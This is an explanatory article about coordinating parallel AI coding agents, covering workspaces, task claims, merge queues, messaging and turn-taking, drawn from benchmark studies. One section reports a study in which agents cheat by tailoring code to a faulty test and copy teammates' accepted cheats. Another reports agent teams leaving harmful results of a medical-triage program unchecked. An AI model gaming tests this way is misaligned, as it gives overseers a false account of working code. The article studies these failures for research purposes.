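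Muku tested live agents in a few situations. In one, an agent renamed an invoice field and changed its unit from dollars to cents while another agent wrote code that used the field. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged code worked in all 15 runs with the planner, but in none of 15 with warnings and none of 15 without coordination. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it worked in three of five runs with the planner. But agents learned from the warning only that a teammate might be editing something, while the planner gave them the field's new name and unit. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of planning from that of better information.

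In five other runs, Opus agents were told to stay out of a file, and all of them did. With so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 43%.

Planning also takes the supervisor's time. In the earlier capacity example, where 20% of pairs conflict each hour and each repair takes 10 minutes, one person can supervise four agents. If a better division of the work cut the conflict rate to 5%, five agents would need 55 minutes of supervision per hour. That would leave 5 minutes for planning, or one minute per agent. A supervisor who spends two minutes per agent on planning each hour could still supervise only four.

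### Worktrees, containers and separate machines

Worktrees share the repository's stored history, so each agent can have separate files without a full copy of the repository. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses worktrees to run its agents in parallel.

Giving each agent its own copy of the files prevents silent overwriting. In 140 of the 804 coordination failures that Li and colleagues labeled, an agent overwrote source files or finished output. With Git worktrees, both versions survive, and Git reports any overlap when somebody merges them. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* explains that these conflicts would otherwise corrupt files unnoticed while the agents worked. The developer or an agent still has to resolve the conflicts.

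Worktrees can hide a semantic conflict for longer than a shared folder would. If one agent renames a function that another agent calls, the second agent may find out in a shared folder as soon as it runs its tests, but in separate worktrees both agents' tests pass until the merge. *Claim Plane* (2026) argues that worktrees do not establish that two planned changes are compatible, and proposes that agents declare what they intend to change before they write anything.

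A container gives a program its own file system and, usually, its own network ports. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer. Both separate more than a worktree does:

| | Project files | Temporary folders and ports | Installed programs | Memory, processor and disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worktree | Separate | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Container | Separate | Usually separate | Separate | Shared |
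| Virtual machine on its own hardware | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |

Separate containers would have prevented the earlier clashes over a temporary folder and the machine's copy of Git. None of these arrangements separates an external database or service. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* suggests giving each worktree on a machine its own settings file, scratch database and range of ports.

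Two companies published first-hand accounts of much larger runs in early 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used agents to build a web browser, with most runs peaking at several hundred agents. Neither project had a person answering each agent's questions, and neither account compares the result with what fewer agents would have produced. Both are useful evidence of how agents interfere in large numbers, but not of how many agents one person can supervise.

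Carlini gave each agent its own container and copy of the repository. Lin also gave each agent a copy of the repository but ran all the agents on one large machine, where the disk became the bottleneck because hundreds of them were compiling at once. The agents also had to wait for each other because Git and Cargo, the build tool for the Rust programming language, use shared locks. In a later run, the browser's code was split into many self-contained packages, which greatly reduced compile time and made the agents several times as productive.

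A developer's laptop reaches such limits much sooner. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), a summary of a talk by an engineering manager at Cursor, explains that Cursor gave each agent its own virtual machine because agents on one machine compete for its resources.

### Claiming tasks

Separate workspaces don't stop two agents from doing the same job. To prevent this, an agent can claim a task before starting it, so that the others choose something else. Sarkar built a tool for this called grite, which keeps a shared log of tasks inside Git, and tested it with up to 32 scripted agents. Each script repeatedly picked a task from a fixed pool and marked it complete. These are the results with 32 agents:

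| | No coordination | Claims only | Claims and a record of finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions that repeated a finished task | 78% | 64% | 0% |
| Different tasks completed per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |

Claims alone did not prevent most of the repetition, because a claim keeps other agents off a task only while one agent is working on it. After that agent finishes and releases its claim, another can pick the same task again. The repetition disappeared only when the scripts also checked which tasks were finished.

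The fall to 0% follows almost directly from the rules, since the scripts in that condition always checked the record and skipped any task it listed as finished. A language model might not do this, and it can ignore claims in grite because they are advisory. The tasks were also abstract units with no code behind them, which made repeats easy to recognize. Two real tickets with different names can require the same fix, and a record of finished tickets would not show the overlap. Sarkar leaves testing with live agents to future work.

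Carlini had live agents lock a task by adding a text file named after it to a shared folder in the repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git's synchronization forced the second to pick a different one.

Locks worked badly at Cursor, where all the agents coordinated through one shared file that an agent had to lock before updating. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Locks worked better for Carlini, perhaps largely because each agent locked only its own task rather than a file they all shared. Making locks expire also helps when agents forget to release them. In grite, a claim lapses after a set time unless the agent renews it.

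Cursor next let agents read the shared file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead.

### Dividing roles

Cursor solved most of these problems by separating planning from programming. Planner agents study the code, create tasks, and can hand part of their area to additional planners. Each worker agent completes one task and reports to the planner that requested it, without contacting other workers.

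Lin also tried an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to wait for it, and Lin removed it after finding that the workers could handle conflicts themselves. A developer who personally merges every change is in much the same position as the integrator. Carlini's agents also resolved their own merge conflicts, which were frequent, and Geng and Neubig's system returns each conflict to the agent whose commit caused it. Having agents resolve conflicts could greatly reduce the repair time in the capacity calculation. But none of these three accounts measures how often agents resolve conflicts incorrectly, so the developer still needs to test the merged code.

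Carlini assigned some agents to specialized jobs, such as improving performance, writing documentation and criticizing the design. One agent looked for duplicate code and combined it, because the others often reimplemented existing functions. This removes the duplicates but doesn't prevent agents from doing the same work twice.

### Several agents on the same bug

Dividing the work was easy for Carlini's agents while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could pick a different one. It became hard when they tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 agents was no more useful than running one.

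Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to break up the task. A new test program compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took additional tests.

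The method requires a reference implementation. Without one, a developer can still keep the agents from all working on the same bug by assigning it to one agent and pausing the others or moving them to unrelated work until it is fixed.

### Merging through a queue

A merge queue tests finished changes together before they reach the main branch. GitHub's version creates a temporary branch for each pull request, containing the latest main branch, the changes already in the queue and the new request's changes (GitHub, 2023). The request can merge only if the required tests pass on that branch. GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue* recommends merge queues for branches where many people merge changes every day.

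If one request renames a function and the next adds a call to the old name, the second fails in the queue, provided a test runs that call. The fault doesn't reach the main branch, so the other agents don't inherit it, but the agent that wrote the second request has to revise finished work. The queue also misses any fault that the tests don't cover.

The drawback is testing time. If six agents each finish one change an hour and each change takes 20 minutes to test, the queue needs two hours of testing for every hour of work. On one machine, it can merge only three changes an hour. Testing several changes at once requires more machines, and if an early change fails, the queue has to retest the later ones because their temporary branches included it. In a scenario from *Worse Together* (2026), four pull requests need 130 minutes on a shared test machine, but only 105 simulated minutes remain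 before a deadline, so at most three can merge.

A queue that considers one pull request at a time can also make the wrong choice. For *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 581 pull requests for 18 real repositories, about 32 for each. A simple queue merged some unsafe combinations that passed the visible tests. It also rejected requests that worked only as a group, because each failed by itself. None of the three one-at-a-time strategies that Xiong and colleagues tested produced a fully safe result in any repository.

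Language models that could plan the order and combination did only slightly better. Of 324 runs with six models, 226 (69.8%) ended with an unsafe merge, and only 8 delivered the best possible set of changes. These rates don't apply to ordinary queues, because Xiong and colleagues designed theirs to contain such problems. When they told the models how the requests were related, scores for handling related requests were 22 to 50 percentage points higher. A developer who knows that two tasks depend on each other should therefore record the dependency in both pull requests, or combine them into one.

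The two companies reached different conclusions about how strict the tests should be. Late in Carlini's project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that commits had to pass. Lin found that requiring every commit to be completely correct slowed Cursor's system badly. A single small error could halt all work because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin decided to accept a small, steady number of errors, and suggests having an agent regularly update and repair a separate branch for releases.

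Carlini ran 16 agents and Cursor ran hundreds, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A developer running six agents, with tests that take a few minutes, is unlikely to face Cursor's delays, and testing every change before it merges is the safer choice.

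## Letting agents communicate or take turns

Even when a developer divides the work carefully, two tasks sometimes need changes to the same function. The agents can work without seeing each other's changes, exchange messages as they go, or take turns. They often make conflicting changes when they can't see each other's work. Letting them see it can reduce this interference, but they may then copy each other's mistakes, which can make their failures more correlated.

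### Two agents with overlapping tasks

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements using ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of tasks from 11 open-source repositories. One task in each pair came from an existing benchmark, and the researchers or a language model wrote the other as a request that a different developer might make. A pair counted as solved only if the final code accomplished both tasks.

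In the 85 pairs labeled contradictory, both tasks change the same code, and separate solutions clash even though one design can satisfy both requests. One such pair concerns a function in Ansible, an automation tool, that checks whether a word is a valid variable name. The first task makes the rules stricter, which requires rewriting the body of the function. The second adds an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. A correct solution to both tasks includes the option and applies the stricter rules to each part of a dotted name.

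In each of the 70 complementary pairs, the two tasks need a common interface. In one pair, the first task is to identify the model of a network switch, and the second is to use that identification to label the switch's software.

Mediratta and colleagues kept a contradictory pair only if the two reference solutions failed the tests when merged. The results therefore measure how well agents handle overlapping tasks, not how often tasks overlap. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs, and three open-weight models, each in two harnesses, on all 155 pairs. The table gives the share of pairs solved, averaged across the six model and harness combinations for the open-weight models.

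| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent given both tasks | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, with messages at any time | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
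| Parallel, with messages and the other agent's task | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Four alternating turns | 50% | 80% | 52% | 70% |

A single agent given both tasks scored highest, or tied for highest, in every column. Mediratta and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because nobody in a large organization can collect everyone's requests before work starts. But a developer who assigns all the tasks knows them in advance and can give two overlapping ones to the same agent.

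Letting one agent finish before the other started recovered most of the performance lost when they worked in parallel. With only 35 complementary pairs, Opus's improvement on them could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but its improvement on contradictory pairs was clear. All six open-weight combinations improved significantly on both kinds of pair. Adding two more turns raised costs without reliably increasing the number of pairs solved.

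Taking turns used about as many tokens as working in parallel. On contradictory pairs of tasks, Opus agents taking turns used 1.18 times as many tokens as one agent doing both tasks, and those working in parallel used 1.17 times as many. On complementary pairs, the figures were 1.12 and 1.14. These counts weight tokens roughly by price.

Task order sometimes affected success. For the open-weight models, doing the original benchmark task second lowered success on contradictory pairs from 60% to 46%. A developer couldn't use this result as a rule for ordering two new tasks.

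Telling agents about each other made no significant difference with Opus and helped only two of the six open-weight combinations, both on complementary pairs. Letting agents exchange messages gave the open-weight models small but consistent gains over only telling them about each other. On contradictory pairs, messaging used 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as a single agent.

### Why correct patches failed together

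The parallel agents mostly did their own tasks well. On contradictory pairs, one of the two unaware Opus agents passed its own tests 68% of the time and the other 92%. At least one passed in 98% of pairs, so the share in which both passed was

68% + 92% − 98% = 62%

Yet the combined code passed in only 16% of pairs. Letting each agent run its own tests while it worked raised the share of pairs in which both agents' code passed separately to 98%, but the combined code still passed in only 38%. A single agent given both tasks and both sets of tests solved 98% of the pairs.

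Mediratta and colleagues read every failed Opus run in the single-agent and parallel conditions. In the single-agent runs, 92% of the failures were ordinary programming mistakes. In the parallel runs, 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs involved two patches that each passed alone, and nearly all of those patches conflicted in Git. Semantic conflicts were more common on complementary pairs, where 53% of the failures involved patches that merged cleanly but used incompatible names, function arguments or data formats.

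ParallACT may overstate how hard it is to combine such patches. Mediratta and colleagues tried applying both sets of edits, merging them with Git, and having a very small language model resolve the conflicts. They counted a pair as solved if any of these methods worked. On contradictory pairs, the small model raised the success rate of unaware open-weight agents from 9% with Git to 19%. A developer could instead give both branches and both task descriptions to a capable agent, but the benchmark did not test this.

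### Why messages helped so little

The Opus agents usually wrote to each other before they started editing, but they read their messages too late. They left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. Agents checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work.

On contradictory pairs, 88% of the agents' conversations were about the shared code, and 59% ended with a concrete agreement. But 61% of the runs with an agreement still produced a merge conflict, and only 19% of those conflicting runs passed. Some agents agreed on a design but then both edited the same function, where differences in variable names, quotation marks or import order were enough to cause a conflict. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

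Agreeing on who would edit the shared code seems to matter more than agreeing on its design. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the other's full task, 85% of conversations on contradictory pairs assigned the shared code to one agent. Conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs passed 61% of the time with an assigned owner and 29% without one, but only about seven runs had no owner. In 15% of runs, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, so the work was no longer parallel.

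*CooperBench* found the same weakness in older models. Its agents knew they had a partner and could send it messages. Across 652 tasks, pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, each adding one feature, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent adding both. Agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly increase success. They could agree on which lines each would edit and still choose incompatible values for the same setting.

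Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs where an agent's first message contained a plan and in 51% of the others. Agents in runs without conflicts also mentioned more file paths and line numbers. This suggests that early, specific messages help, but agents that planned early may also have done better for other reasons.

*CooperBench* examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent had received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26%, the agents failed to exchange necessary information or answer questions. An agent often could not check its partner's promise because it could not see the partner's branch.

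The problem also grew with the number of agents. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if every added agent brings another feature that can fail. But the observed drop was larger than it would have been if each feature had the same independent chance of success, which would have given rates of about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

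Splitting the work does not by itself cause the failures. A later version of *CooperBench* reports that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

Information can help agents when it arrives in time. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, the short message about a changed function helped an agent that only needed to call the function correctly and had no shared code to negotiate over.

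### Taking turns

The second agent in a hand-off can undo the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted an overwrite whenever an agent removed at least half the lines the previous agent had just added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs of requests and 5% on complementary pairs. Runs with an overwrite satisfied both requests 26% of the time, compared with 55% for runs without one.

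Overwrites doubled from 15% to 30% of hand-offs when the second agent was shown the edit history, which the researchers had expected to help it preserve the earlier work. Agents often took the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced them. When the agents alternated, the history also made it easy for each to restore its own version. The share of runs in which one agent removed lines and the other put them back rose from 15% to 39%.

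In these hand-offs, the second agent knew that another agent had worked on the code but not what that agent's task was. A developer can include the first task's description and tests in the second agent's instructions. Nobody has tested this in a hand-off, but it gives the second agent much of the information that the single agent had.

The CooperBench website (2026) reports a rerun with GPT-5.5 that combined parallel work with turn-taking. A lead agent and a second agent each added a feature, and then the lead merged the second agent's patch into its own work and ran the tests.

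| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent adds both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents share changes through Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and second agent, with a task list and shared notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The lead agent worked alone for a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds after the other agent finished, about half the total time. Together, the two agents solved more tasks than a single agent but took longer, even though the single agent ran on a more heavily loaded computer. In smaller tests of about 50 tasks, removing the task list lowered the number solved from 31 to 20, and removing the shared notes lowered it to 15.

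Taking turns gives up some of the speed that made parallel agents attractive in the first place. Suppose that each task takes an hour and that repairing a failed combination takes *r* hours. With the failure rates for Opus on contradictory pairs, the average times are

parallel: 1 + 0.84*r* hours

in turns: 2 + 0.46*r* hours

Parallel work finishes sooner on average if repairs take less than about 2.6 hours, even on tasks chosen because they clash. For complementary pairs, the limit is 5 hours. But the developer has to arrange a repair after 84% of the parallel runs and 46% of the sequential ones. If each repair takes 10 minutes of the developer's attention, the average is 8.4 minutes per pair when agents work in parallel and 4.6 when they take turns. A developer with little attention to spare may therefore prefer to have agents take turns, and can give the waiting agent an unrelated task.

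Parallel work doesn't always save time either. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compared ways of dividing two software projects among agents. Giving separate files to separate agents roughly halved the time on one project but took 5% longer than sequential work on the other. Giving closely connected files to the same agent took 60% and 40% as long as sequential work. The resulting code also passed more tests on average, though the results for one project varied greatly between runs.

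### How one agent's cheating spreads

Agents that see each other's work can copy it too readily. In the *CooperBench* rerun, 32% of the pairs that shared changes through Git submitted identical patches. Each agent had pulled in its partner's changes, and both ended up with the same feature, so one of the two features was lost.

Agents can also copy behavior that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automated check, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task as specified. Agents that cheated made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's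 input.

Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted for the same problem, labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing the cheat. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and with that sentence included, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone's work. Vaid later planted accepted cheats in the record to isolate their effect. With no cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and with one cheat, 96% did. The share rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

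Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. This may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In one experiment, a model reviewed the submissions and approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code still cheated. The code showed them a way to pass the test, even though it was labeled as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop this.

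Warnings worked best before the record marked the cheat as accepted. When the cheat had no label, a chat message from an honest agent cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. Once it was marked as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

A shared record can turn one agent's misconduct into a correlated failure. If five agents each had a 94% chance of copying a cheat they had all seen, all five would copy it 73% of the time. If they worked alone and each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all five would cheat fewer than two times in a million.

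Vaid's teammates all worked on the same problem, but developers usually give each agent a different one. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% with an earlier accepted cheat and 32% without. Starting a new session for each task therefore removes most of the carry-over. Vaid used short programming problems with one faulty test each and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often agents start cheating in ordinary repositories.

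### When no agent checks the whole

Agents that divide a job may each do their own part and leave the combined result unchecked. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight coding agents that used the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

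It could not meet both the sepsis target and the cost target. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, so the average cost was at least $1,445. The second task, a news recommender, had a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. A lower safety score therefore reflects a different compromise, not simply worse programming. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's compromise as their standard.

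Teams usually scored lower on safety than single agents, but the gap varied widely by model and task. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. A language model read the agents' transcripts and found that teams less often tested the finished program, noticed harmful results or tried to fix them. Differences in these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but 16% on the recommender, where the link was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these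 behaviors but did not assign them, so the analysis doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

The researchers did assign the remedies. The table gives the percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
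| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The manager made a coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any file, and wrote the specification before dividing the work. Together, these two measures were the most reliable remedy, though they did not fully close the gap on the recommender. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety, and neither did telling every agent it was responsible.

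Results for Claude Opus 4.1 were similar on ten further tasks, in which agents wrote consulting proposals. The experiments used only Claude models, and the agents were building one product together. Agents on separate tickets have even less reason to check the merged program, so a developer has to check it or assign an agent to do so. Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest that this agent should also have permission to fix the problems it finds.

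### Choosing an arrangement

A developer can choose an arrangement for each group of tasks:

| Situation | Arrangement | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks change the same function | Give both to one agent, or run them in sequence | Tested directly on two-task pairs, with several models |
| A second agent continues in the same code | Tell it what the first task was and which tests must keep passing | Untested; showing it only the edit history made overwriting more common |
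| One task changes an interface that another uses, but they edit different code | Send the new name, arguments and data format before the second agent starts | Tested on deliberately constructed changes |
| Two agents must edit shared code at the same time | Name one owner for that code | Associated with success in a few dozen runs |
| Tasks are unrelated | Keep the agents apart, with a new session for each task | New sessions reduced the carry-over of cheating; nobody has tested the effect on ordinary coding mistakes |
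| Several agents' changes form one product | Make one agent or person responsible for testing and repairing the whole | Tested for safety goals in teams of nine Claude agents |

Agents can share an interface change only if they know about it in advance. If the first agent will decide the new interface as it works, the second can wait until that part is merged, as with a planner like Muku's. Claiming tasks keeps agents from duplicating work but doesn't settle how two different tasks should change the same function.

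A developer can still make progress on other work while some tasks run in sequence. Suppose there are five one-hour tasks, two of which change the same function. Four agents can start at once. Three take one unrelated task each, and the fourth does the two overlapping tasks one after the other. The work takes two hours instead of one, but three agents are free for other tasks after the first hour.
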